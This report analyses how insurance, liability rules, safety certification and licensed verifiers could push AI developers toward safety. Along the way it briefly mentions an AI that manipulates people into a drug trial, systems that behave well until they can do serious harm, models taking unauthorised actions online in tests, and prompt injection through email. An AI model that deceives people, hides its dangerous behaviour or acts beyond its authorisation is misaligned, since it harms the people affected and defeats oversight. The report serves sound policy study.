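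Several groups want the government to cover losses above what the private market can bear. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare such a backstop now and introduce it in stages once there is better data on losses. Insurers would pay first, AI developers would jointly pay the next part, and the government would pay the rest, much as under American law on nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues favour a similar arrangement. They warn that insurers could otherwise stop covering AI after a disaster, as many stopped covering terrorism after September 2001. The lack of insurance then grounded airlines and halted building projects until the government stepped in.

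A government backstop risks moral hazard, since developers and insurers may take less care if taxpayers bear the largest losses. Trout and colleagues answer that taxpayers already bear these losses, because no government could credibly refuse to help after a disaster. A formal backstop at least lets the government demand safety measures or charge for the coverage. But Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the US backstop for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy and that there is evidence it has made policyholders less careful.

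The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe before one happened. Insurers and the drug company Merck spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 cyberattack.

A backstop mainly helps victims and keeps insurers in the market. It gives developers a reason to be careful only if they pay part of the loss themselves or pay the government more when their models are more dangerous.

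### Two kinds of mandate

A developer has little reason to buy insurance against damages it could never pay, and insurers don't want to sell it. A government could make insurance compulsory, but the effect would depend heavily on what the law required. Trout compares two designs for such a law.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
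| What it covers | Many harms, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the collapse of a power grid |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Can the insurer exclude catastrophes? | Yes | Not the named ones |
| Can a developer use its own captive? | Yes | No |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for business under the broad mandate. They would add a surcharge because the risk is unfamiliar, but also offer discounts to win customers and collect data. Most would estimate the risk roughly and correct the estimate as claims came in. This works for harms such as bad chatbot advice, which lead to claims every year. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Captives move money within the company and bring in no outside judgement.

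The broad mandate would therefore mostly cover accidents that customers already complain about, and Trout thinks it would do little to improve safety.

Under the narrow mandate, an insurer would have to study how a catastrophe could happen before selling any cover, because the first claim might cost it $2 billion. Like the nuclear insurers, it could afford to hire engineers to inspect each customer. Trout would also require the insurer to have a high financial strength rating, so that it couldn't win business by charging too little and then fail to pay claims.

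Finding an insurer to sell the policy is difficult. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of roughly 6–10% of the limit. Insurers would probably not offer limits much above $500 million.

At 6–10% of the limit, a $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million a year. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit, or $150,000 to $1.5 million for the same amount of cover. The higher premium would match the expected loss only if the insurer had to pay the full limit once every 10 to 17 years. Much of it would probably compensate the insurer for uncertainty and for the money it had to hold in reserve.

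### A mutual or a compulsory pool

To solve the supply problem, Trout would let frontier developers set up a mutual and insure one another. If they failed to agree, the government would make insurance companies form a *joint underwriting association*, a pool in which insurers share risks that none of them would take alone.

The mutual would cost developers less than the pool because it would return any surplus to its members, and it would probably do more to prevent losses. The threat of the pool is meant to push developers into forming the mutual.

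Either body would probably be the only seller of this cover, so no rival insurer could benefit from the safety research it paid for. Suppose five developers each have $2 billion of cover and a 2% annual chance of a disaster that uses all of it. If a research programme costing $30 million a year reduced each developer's chance to 1.5%, it would save the mutual $50 million a year in expected claims. The mutual would therefore fund the programme, but no developer would do so alone, because its own share of the saving would be only $10 million.

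But the mutual would count only the losses it had to pay. If each disaster would do $50 billion of harm, the programme would prevent $1.25 billion of expected harm a year, but the mutual would save only 4% of that, or $50 million. It would turn down a $100 million programme with the same effect, although the public would gain more than twelve times its cost. A higher limit would make more research worth funding, but would also be harder to finance.

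A government could require the mutual or the pool to spend a fixed share of its premiums on research. If the five developers each paid 6% of a $2 billion limit, premiums would total $600 million a year, and 5% of that would pay for the $30 million programme. The law would also need to specify who gets the results. A mutual might share them only with its members, which would make the research a club good and exclude careless developers outside the mutual.

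The pool would save as much on claims as the mutual, so it would have a similar financial reason to fund the programme. But its members would be insurers that had been forced to join, and they might prefer to raise premiums and wait for the law to change. They would also know less about AI than a mutual would, because developers could lend engineers to a mutual, as nuclear operators have done for inspections.

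However, a mutual with five members can't spread risk very widely. If one of them caused a disaster, the other four would have to help pay for it just as customers and investors were losing faith in the whole industry. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to work with established insurers but don't expect them to provide most of the money.

### Damages for near misses

If a catastrophe causes more damage than anyone could pay for, insurance cannot make the developer pay afterwards. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil suggests making developers pay beforehand, when a smaller accident reveals that a much worse one was possible. A court would add *punitive damages*, an amount beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the uninsurable risk the developer had taken.

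Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. The harm is limited enough that a company could pay for it. But the system's makers never intended it to deceive people, and a more capable system with the same tendency might do far more damage.

If there are *N* near misses for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would do harm worth *H*, then damages of *H*/*N* for each near miss would make developers pay for the whole risk on average. This works only if a developer or its insurer can afford *H*/*N*.

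If no one could collect more than $20 billion from one developer, the damages could account for a catastrophe costing up to $20 trillion if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only up to $200 billion if there were 10. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs.

Near misses may be rarest for the most worrying systems. An AI system that misbehaves openly will probably cause small accidents first, but one that behaves well until it can do serious damage gives no warning. A court also can't award punitive damages for a near miss, however dangerous, unless there is a victim who can sue. Several alarming incidents in the summer of 2026 left few such victims. CSIS reports that models took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute,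 and that none of the summer's publicised break-ins did substantial harm.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) makes four criticisms of the proposal. Punitive damages have never worked this way and might breach the constitutional right to due process. Accidents linked to uninsurable risks may be hard to identify. Courts' estimates of those risks would vary widely and miss much of the available information. Finally, the damages would send developers such an unclear signal that they might spend their money on lawyers instead of safety.

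Weil's approach has an advantage over a $2 billion insurance policy, because the damages can reflect a harm much larger than the policy's limit. But it also makes developers harder to insure, because an insurer that had to pay these awards would need to predict both how often near misses happen and how much harm a jury will think they could have caused.

### A fee for each training run

Trout proposed in the same paper that the government charge developers directly for uninsurable risks. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computation would have to pay the government an *indemnity fee* for each training run. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for uninsurable disasters.

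Suppose officials value the harm from a disaster at $1 trillion, and experts put the chance that a training run will lead to it at 0.01%. The fee would be $100 million. If a new safeguard led the experts to halve their estimate, the fee would fall to $50 million. The developer pays before anything happens, so the fee can give it a reason to prevent even a catastrophe that would leave no one to collect damages. In this respect the fee is more like a tax than insurance.

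The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, who know the most about their own models. Nobody can check an estimate of a disaster that hasn't happened, so Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more money if it is more common than the experts predicted. For example, if they expected 20% of experts to put a risk above 1%, and 40% do, everyone who gave that answer gets a bonus.

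The method assumes that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do. Their honest answer therefore seems to them the most likely to prove more common than predicted. But this works only if they also expect most of the others to be honest.

Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, since doing so could lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, and having independent experts greatly outnumber developers. Developers could still agree to all give low estimates, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. The government would fine developers for colluding and reward anyone who reported it. However, a developer might exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models.

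The fee would also reward a developer's own precautions only if the survey question were about that developer. The paper's sample question is about the likelihood of a disaster from an AI trained with a given amount of computation. A fee based on the answer would encourage both smaller training runs and research that makes all large models safer, but two developers training equally large models would pay the same fee even if one were more careful.

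Some of the money would return to the industry through a matching scheme for safety research called *quadratic financing*. To set a project's total budget, the government takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the results and squares the sum. If five developers each gave $1 million, the project would get $25 million, of which the government would add $20 million. If a single developer gave $5 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favours projects that many developers find useful, which are the ones each developer would hope others will fund. It also gives developers a reason to trade contributions to one another's favourite projects, which would be easy to arrange in an industry with only a few large companies.

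### Objections to an insurance mandate

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safer AI company from a more dangerous one. Trout agrees that this is difficult but replies that an insurer can still require particular precautions. Trout also argues that even a crude premium would discourage a company from expanding too fast, though it wouldn't make the company more careful. A single insurer also has no competitors' prices to check its own against.

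*Catastrophe bonds* could provide a check on the price of insurance. Investors in these bonds earn interest and lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest they demand partly reflects how likely they think the disaster is. But Trout and colleagues point out that investors know far less about the models than the developers do. The bonds are also expensive, because the issuer must set aside the full amount in advance, and they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

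Pricing is harder still because developers control information about their models and may not let an insurer examine the most dangerous ones. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers facing restricted models must "price uncertainty rather than risk". A narrow mandate would give the insurer some power to demand access, because a developer couldn't legally operate without cover. Trout and colleagues also suggest that governments share summary results from their classified tests of AI models.

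They doubt that developers would voluntarily report embarrassing near misses, and want the law to require reports of severe incidents. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Without such rules, a developer could withhold its worst test results from its insurer for the same reason it withholds them from the public.

With a mutual, the worry is instead that members will agree to hold one another to lax standards. Each has some reason not to, because it would help pay for the others' disasters. Trout and colleagues think a mutual could be independent enough of any one member to restrain it. But it would be less able to restrain all of them at once. If every developer wanted to release its models sooner, they could lower the mutual's standards together, and the public would bear most of the added risk. Outside insurers covering a large share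 of the losses could object, as could a regulator with the power to reject the mutual's standards.

A mandate could also stop AI development if nobody offered the required cover. Trout calls this a "pyrrhic victory" for safety, so the mutual or the pool would need to be ready before the law took effect. Small developers might still have to close. At a premium of 6% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million a year, which Google could afford but most start-ups couldn't. Trout suggests that smaller developers could buy less cover, but a small company can still build a dangerous model.

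Some people might welcome a halt because they think nobody should build a technology that nobody will insure. Weil similarly argues that liability slows development only when a product's expected harm approaches its benefits, because otherwise the developer and customers can pay for the harm and continue.

The argument is weaker for insurance, because an insurer may refuse cover even when the expected harm is low. In the example of the 1,000 companies, making their accidents happen together raised the cost of cover more than fivefold without changing the expected harm. An insurer's refusal may be due to a shortage of capital or data as much as to the danger of the technology.

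## What a safety certificate tells buyers

Businesses that can't buy much insurance against AI accidents can still ask sellers for evidence that their products are safe. But sellers have a reason to exaggerate, so buyers may want an outsider's opinion.

*Certification* is a public statement by an outside body that a product or company meets a *standard*, a written list of requirements. An *audit* is the examination that establishes this. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) point out in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* that a company can adopt good practices without telling anyone, but it seeks a certificate to show to others.

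A *rating* grades products on a scale, as crash-test stars do, while a certificate often records only a pass. A *warranty* commits someone to pay if the product is faulty, but a certifier may make no such commitment. Edelman (2009) reports in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that the terms of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, even prohibited users from relying on its certificates.

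### Hidden quality

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how hidden quality can ruin a market. He used the example of used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't. Buyers therefore won't pay extra for a car just because the seller says it's good, and owners of good cars stop offering them for sale.

The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose half of those on the market are safe. A safe agent is worth $10 million to a buyer and costs its developer $8 million to supply, while an unsafe one is worth $4 million and costs $3 million. Buyers who can't tell them apart pay the average value, $7 million. Developers of safe agents lose $1 million on each sale at that price, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only unsafe agents remain, they pay $4 million. Nobody sells a safe agent, even though buyers value one at $2 million more than it costs to supply.

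A certificate can bring the safe agents back if it is cheaper for their developers to get than for developers of unsafe agents. The economist Michael Spence worked out the conditions for this in 1973, using education as the example. King and colleagues explain that employers can use a college diploma to identify productive workers even if college teaches nothing useful. College must take less effort or money for productive workers than for others, and the extra pay for graduates must make it worthwhile only for the productive workers.

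In the table, buyers are initially willing to pay $10 million for a certified agent and $4 million for an uncertified one, so a certificate is worth $6 million to a developer.

| What the certifier requires | Cost of passing, safe agent | Cost of passing, unsafe agent | Who gets a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding test | $1m | $7m | Only developers of safe agents |
| Questionnaire | $0.2m | $0.2m | Everyone |
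| Demanding test, with cheaper repairs | $1m | $5m | Everyone, after repairs |

With the demanding test, the developer of a safe agent makes a $1 million profit after paying for it. The developer of an unsafe agent would have to spend $7 million, mostly on repairs, to raise the agent's price by $6 million, so that developer doesn't apply. Buyers can therefore trust the certificate.

If the certifier only asks developers to fill in a questionnaire, they all get the certificate. Buyers who notice this go back to paying $7 million, and the safe developers leave again.

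If repairs are cheaper, so that making an unsafe agent safe enough to pass costs $5 million, every developer gets a certificate here too. The certificate no longer distinguishes one developer from another, but every agent is now safe. A certificate that everyone holds may therefore be worthless or very successful, and buyers can tell which only by learning what applicants had to do to get it.

### Why a certifier might reveal very little

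*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a range of circumstances, a certifier with no competitors serves its own interests best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum.

Suppose 100 developers have each already built an agent, and the agents' values to buyers are spread evenly between zero and $10 million. If the certifier publishes the exact value of each agent it examines, its most profitable fee is $2.5 million. The 50 developers whose agents are worth more than $5 million pay the fee, so the certifier collects $125 million. Buyers will pay $2.5 million for an uncertified agent, because the remaining agents are worth that much on average.

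Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every agent that isn't completely worthless. Buyers will pay $5 million for a certified agent, because that is what certified agents are worth on average. If buyers assume that any agent without a certificate is worthless, practically every developer will pay a fee of almost $5 million for certification. The certificate tells buyers almost nothing, but the certifier collects nearly $500 million, four times as much as before.

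In this example the agents already exist, so the certificate can't improve them. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) analyses a seller that can choose how good to make its product. The certifier's information gives the seller a reason to improve it, but quality is still lower than it would be if buyers had full information. Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know, but doesn't always.

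Certifiers often report only that a product passed. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, usually keep the exact results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy it uses. Simple labels help busy buyers, so a pass mark alone doesn't prove that a certifier is hiding something.

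### Privacy seals on websites

TRUSTe's record shows that certification can fail badly. Microsoft, eBay and other websites displayed its seal, and in 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private certifiers like it as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

Edelman examined about half a million of the most popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he was on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail that came back. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. The table compares sites that held TRUSTe's seal, or a rival seal from BBBOnLine, with those that didn't.

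| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a sensible user's opinion of a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was more common among untrustworthy sites, about 0.38% of which had it, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy sites.

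The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or email forms, and when he controlled for each site's popularity. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that TRUSTe's customers ran complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it. According to Edelman, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required any site to change anything. It had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. The sites it certified paid its fees, so strictness would have cost it money.

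TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with the findings, because TRUSTe could turn away the worst applicants and still certify a less trustworthy group than average if untrustworthy sites were especially keen to apply.

TRUSTe's better defence is that its rules didn't cover most of what SiteAdvisor measured. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking the rules. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. An AI certificate could mislead buyers in the same way if they took a pass on one set of risks as evidence about all risks.

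Sites kept paying for a seal that should have made users more suspicious, and Edelman suggests this was because users were slow to learn. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies that gave the seal a good name, and less reputable companies later took advantage of it. None of the 28 sites TRUSTe certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 certified sites were. These percentages are based on SiteAdvisor's later tests, so they assume that the sites hadn't changed in the meantime.

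BBBOnLine investigated applicants more thoroughly, and its sites look better in the table. But with only three bad sites among 287, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the estimate was reversed among sites with forms or downloads. BBBOnLine was also slow, had a backlog, and eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants, seemingly because so few sites had joined. Since the stricter certifier lost out, the competition in Lizzeri's model may not help buyers much in practice.

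### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, has a better but still mixed record. The International Organization for Standardization introduced it in 1996. To qualify, a factory must set environmental objectives, train its staff, assign responsibilities and check its own performance. The standard doesn't limit how much the factory can pollute.

King and colleagues followed 7,899 American manufacturing facilities from 1995 to 2001. They compared how much toxic waste each facility generated with an estimate of what was normal for its industry and number of employees. Facilities with a certificate performed worse than their peers.

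The certificate was informative to buyers because certified facilities were more likely to have a working environmental management system, and facilities with such a system tended to improve the following year. King and colleagues found no significant evidence that the certificate itself led to improvement, but they warn that most facilities hadn't held one for long. Facilities were more likely to get certified if their potential buyers were far away or abroad and so found it harder to check on them.

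Spence's conditions evidently didn't hold, since dirtier factories had at least as much reason to get certified as cleaner ones. King and colleagues see a paradox in designing a standard that helps poor performers improve, because those companies will want the certificate too, and it then won't show which companies were good to begin with.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied whether factories obeyed clean-air laws, which isn't the same as how much they polluted. Of the 3,709 American facilities they studied, 151 had a certificate. In 2000 and 2001, the certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about 4 days a year. After adjusting for past compliance, inspections and other influences on which facilities sought a certificate, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time out of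 compliance by about 25 days a year.

Most of that effect comes from the adjustment, which depends partly on the assumption that a factory's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing whether it gets a certificate. This is debatable, because a dirtier factory may also find the law harder to obey. Potoski and Prakash say their results don't depend on how they treat emissions, but the small raw difference is still a reason for caution.

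Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied over 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than others did. Certified facilities could still be dirtier than average. If a factory generates 50% more waste than its peers and reduces the excess to 30% after getting a certificate, it has improved, but a buyer looking for a clean supplier would still do better elsewhere.

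The benefits also seem to depend on the kind of pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, compared countries between 1991 and 2005 and found that a 1% increase in the use of ISO 14001 was associated with a 0.064% fall in emissions of sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant. If that relationship held for large changes, doubling the number of certificates would be associated with a fall of about 4%. They found no significant relationship for water pollution. They had expected a weaker relationship there because water pollution is harder to see, and companies, regulators and campaigners pay more attention to visible pollution.

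*The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) found a similar limit among American makers of transport equipment. Its results suggest that certification could help reduce pollution on large firms' own sites, but that small firms and off-site pollution might need regulation or other incentives. An AI safety certificate might likewise encourage companies to fix the faults people notice while doing little about rare or distant harm.

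### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The company launched in July 2025, planning to offer standards, audits and liability insurance together (Fortune, 2025). Its co-founder Rune Kvist compared the plan to car safety, where independent bodies run the crash tests instead of Toyota.

The January 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 49 controls, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and risks to society. Certification involves quarterly *red teaming* and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026). In red teaming, testers attack the agent to make it misbehave. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains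 that firms such as BSI audit the company's policies and processes.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board (which monitors the world's financial system), illustrates the controls with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company has to show that the agent can use only approved tools and has transaction limits, and that the system records what it does. The company can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. Testers then try to make the agent do things it shouldn't, such as opening restricted data.

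This goes well beyond the self-assessments that TRUSTe accepted. A company can't pass a test attack by describing its good intentions, and a well-designed agent should need fewer repairs to pass than a carelessly designed one, as Spence's first condition requires. Repeated testing also matters, and AIUC says that a new model version, tool or set of permissions should prompt a reassessment of whatever the change affects.

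The tests also produce pass and fail rates for each type of risk, according to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. A buyer who saw those rates would learn more than from the certificate alone. If developers show the rates only to their insurers, or only when they are favorable, what buyers learn is closer to Lizzeri's minimum.

AIUC sells insurance, so if it bears part of the insured losses, it has a reason to test carefully that TRUSTe didn't have. The certificate then works a little like a warranty, except that the insurance protects the policyholder and pays only up to a limit. But AIUC also gains from selling more certificates and policies, so it has some reason to be lenient. And it has no financial reason to look for harm that its policies don't cover. ElevenLabs's own announcement uses the example of an agent that gives a customer incorrect information, a loss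 its business customers can easily imagine.

The certificate's holders include ElevenLabs, the automation company UiPath and Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin. Intercom also helped develop the standard. Companies that build agents know a lot about how those agents fail, but they could steer a standard towards practices they already follow.

No study seems to have tested yet whether agents with the certificate cause less harm than agents without it. Such a study would need a measure of harm independent of the certifier, like the one Edelman had, and would have to separate the effect of certification from differences between the companies that apply and those that don't.

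### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the approach of ISO 14001 to AI. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including who is responsible for them and how it assesses their risks. It doesn't set a maximum rate at which a model may give dangerous answers, or require auditors to measure that rate by attacking the model. A company could therefore have a well-run management system even if its model sometimes breaks into other people's computers.

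ISO 42001 certification is fairly new. ANAB, an American body that approves certifiers, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an auditing firm. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, report that interest surged over the following year, though they work for Schellman, which sells the audits and has a financial interest in demand for them. Sensiba describes the standard as high-level governance and recommends that many companies pursue it alongside AIUC-1, because some of the controls overlap.

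Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, NABCB, requires a certifier to consider whether its ownership, finances or sales commissions threaten its impartiality. The certifier must also consult a range of interested people, such as its clients' customers and government regulators, without letting one interest dominate. These rules should make it harder to buy an undeserved certificate, but even a deserved one only covers how a company manages its AI.

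Judging by ISO 14001, companies with the new certificate will probably be more likely to have a working system for managing AI, and some may improve because of it. But their models won't necessarily be safer than a competitor's, and companies with a poor record might be among the most eager to apply.

### Whose losses the certificates address

Business customers are mostly the ones asking for these certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance lists pressure from customers and procurement teams among the reasons to get AIUC-1. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* calls the six areas of the standard "core enterprise risks" and recommends certification to companies that want to build trust with potential customers, executives or board members.

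The table divides what the certifiers examine according to who benefits.

| What the certifier examines | Benefit to the buyer | Benefit to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1: leaks of data | Fewer lawsuits and lost customers | Protects people whose data the agent holds |
| AIUC-1: unauthorised actions | Less lost money and disruption | Some, if the agent could reach other people's systems |
| AIUC-1: false or offensive answers | Fewer complaints, less bad publicity | Some, if the answers concern or reach outsiders |
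| AIUC-1: use of the agent for cyberattacks or catastrophes | Usually small | Large, if the safeguards work |
| ISO/IEC 42001: management of AI | Evidence of an organised supplier | Depends on which risks the company acts on |

AIUC-1 does address harm to strangers directly. CompliancePoint lists two AIUC-1 controls on risks to society, which call for a company to implement or document safeguards against the use of its agent for cyberattacks and for catastrophic harm. But documenting a safeguard can be much easier than testing one. A company that builds its agent on another developer's model might just describe the protections the developer already provides.

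ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, not just the buyer. The organisation then largely decides for itself how much risk to accept. An auditor can confirm that it carried out the assessment, but not necessarily that its conclusions were right.

Business buyers pay for protection against their own losses, so a certificate designed for them covers risks to the public only where those risks could also cost the buyer money. Suppose a certifier could add either of two tests for AI agents, each costing a developer $200,000. The first would save a buyer $500,000 in mistaken refunds. The second would prevent $5 million of expected harm to strangers, none of which the buyer would have to pay for. A buyer would pay up to $500,000 more for an agent that had passed the first test, but nothing more for one that had passed the second unless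 it cared about strangers. If the law made the buyer pay for a tenth of the harm to strangers, the second test would also be worth $500,000 to it.

The overlap between protecting buyers and protecting others is large for some risks. An attacker who hides instructions in an email could make an agent send out the buyer's confidential files or attack another company, and the same defence might prevent both. The overlap is much smaller when the buyer wants the harmful result, such as when someone uses an agent to write malicious software.

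Testing the finished product also leaves out much of what a frontier developer does. AIUC is surely right that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether an agent built on it is under proper control. But testing a customer service agent with strict limits on what it can do reveals little about how the same model would behave with fewer limits, and nothing about a more capable model that the developer uses only in-house.

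## Licensed private verifiers and protection from lawsuits

Business buyers pay little for tests that protect third parties, but a government can give developers a reason to pass them. It can fine developers that avoid the tests, or give some protection from lawsuits to those that pass. Several recent American proposals would have the government set safety goals and license private bodies to check whether AI developers meet them. These bodies are usually called *independent verification organisations* (IVOs).

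### From regulatory markets to legal protection

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed *regulatory markets* for AI in 2019. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) explains how these markets would work. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to secure them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete for business and may have the power to fine the companies they oversee.

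For example, the government might decide that a model may give useful help with no more than one in 10,000 requests for malicious software. One private regulator might check this by hiring hackers to attack the model, and another by sampling real conversations. Fathom is the main advocate of IVOs. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* gives the usual argument for the arrangement, which is that government can't keep up with the technology and nobody should trust the industry to grade its own work.

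Clark and Hadfield would require companies to take part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), written while Ball was a fellow at Fathom, proposes a voluntary system with an incentive to join. Developers that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, they would be protected from *tort liability*, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, when customers misuse their models.

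Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital probably can't collect much from the criminal, so it sues the developer for making the attack too easy. Under Ball's proposal, a certified developer would win, unless it had been reckless or deceitful. But the protection wouldn't cover harm from a model the developer was using itself, so OpenAI could still have been sued over the Hugging Face break-in.

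This protection gives developers a private benefit that they don't get from customers. Suppose misuse of a model does $25 million of expected harm to strangers each year, and the developer expects to pay only 2% of that because most victims can't prove their case. A $200,000 test would prevent $5 million of the harm but save the developer only $100,000 in damages, so the developer doesn't run it. If passing the test removed all liability for misuse, the developer would save $500,000, which is more than the test costs.

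Strangers as a group would benefit, because they would suffer $5 million less harm and give up only $500,000 in compensation. But most of the developer's reward would come from no longer having to pay for the $20 million of harm that the test doesn't prevent, so the developer would no longer have any financial reason to reduce that harm. The public would also lose some information, because lawsuits can force a company to reveal what it knew.

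Ball thinks suing a developer for its customers' crimes often makes little sense, much as victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a phone company can't easily tell which calls are fraudulent, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can monitor how people use it. Ball's own list of safeguards for frontier developers includes such monitoring.

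Ball also suggests that a private verifier could pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking competition law if they exchange safety research directly. This could help with the part of AI safety that developers are most likely to neglect, but the legal protection wouldn't reward them for sharing, because a developer earns it by meeting the verifier's standard, whether or not its competitors learn anything from it.

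### The laws and bills

The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered broader protection from lawsuits than Ball's proposal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes it as civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, not just for misuse by customers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the protection was an affirmative defence, which a developer has to raise and prove in court. The state attorney general would have chosen the private bodies that could issue certificates.

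The bill, which Fathom sponsored, seemed unlikely to pass in the summer of 2026, but the legislature passed it on 30 August and it became law on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the version that passed directs the state to set up a framework for qualifying and designating IVOs. The summary in MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes independent assessments but doesn't mention protection from lawsuits, so it is unclear whether a certificate will still help a developer in court.

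The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with measurable targets, and the department decides whether to accept them.

If someone sues a developer for injury or property damage, the developer can show the court that it passed verification, provided the verifier checked for that kind of harm. It can't use this evidence if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It also can't use the evidence against the state's own enforcement. The law doesn't specify how much weight the court should give the evidence, so a victim can still argue that the developer was careless and win. Connecticut's lawmakers had considered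 going further. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the state Senate removed a safe harbour programme from an earlier AI bill in the same amendment that added the first version of the pilot.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins. By then it can count how many developers signed up, but 15 months is far too short to learn whether verification prevents rare disasters.

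A Virginia bill would have let a state agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *VITA; artificial intelligence, framework, independent verification organizations* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* instead directs the legislature's technology commission to study whether such a framework is feasible, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

The bipartisan federal FRONTIER Act would return to Clark and Hadfield's idea of compulsory oversight. It has been with a House committee since July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to hire a licensed IVO if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at least every six months, and the developer would have to publish a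 redacted copy.

These assessments would include models that the developer uses only in-house, which certificates for customers do not cover. An IVO that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to stop using the model. The bill does not protect developers from lawsuits, but those that cooperate avoid fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

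| | Status | Who must take part | Who chooses the verifier | What passing earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | Proposal, April 2025 | Nobody | The developer | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
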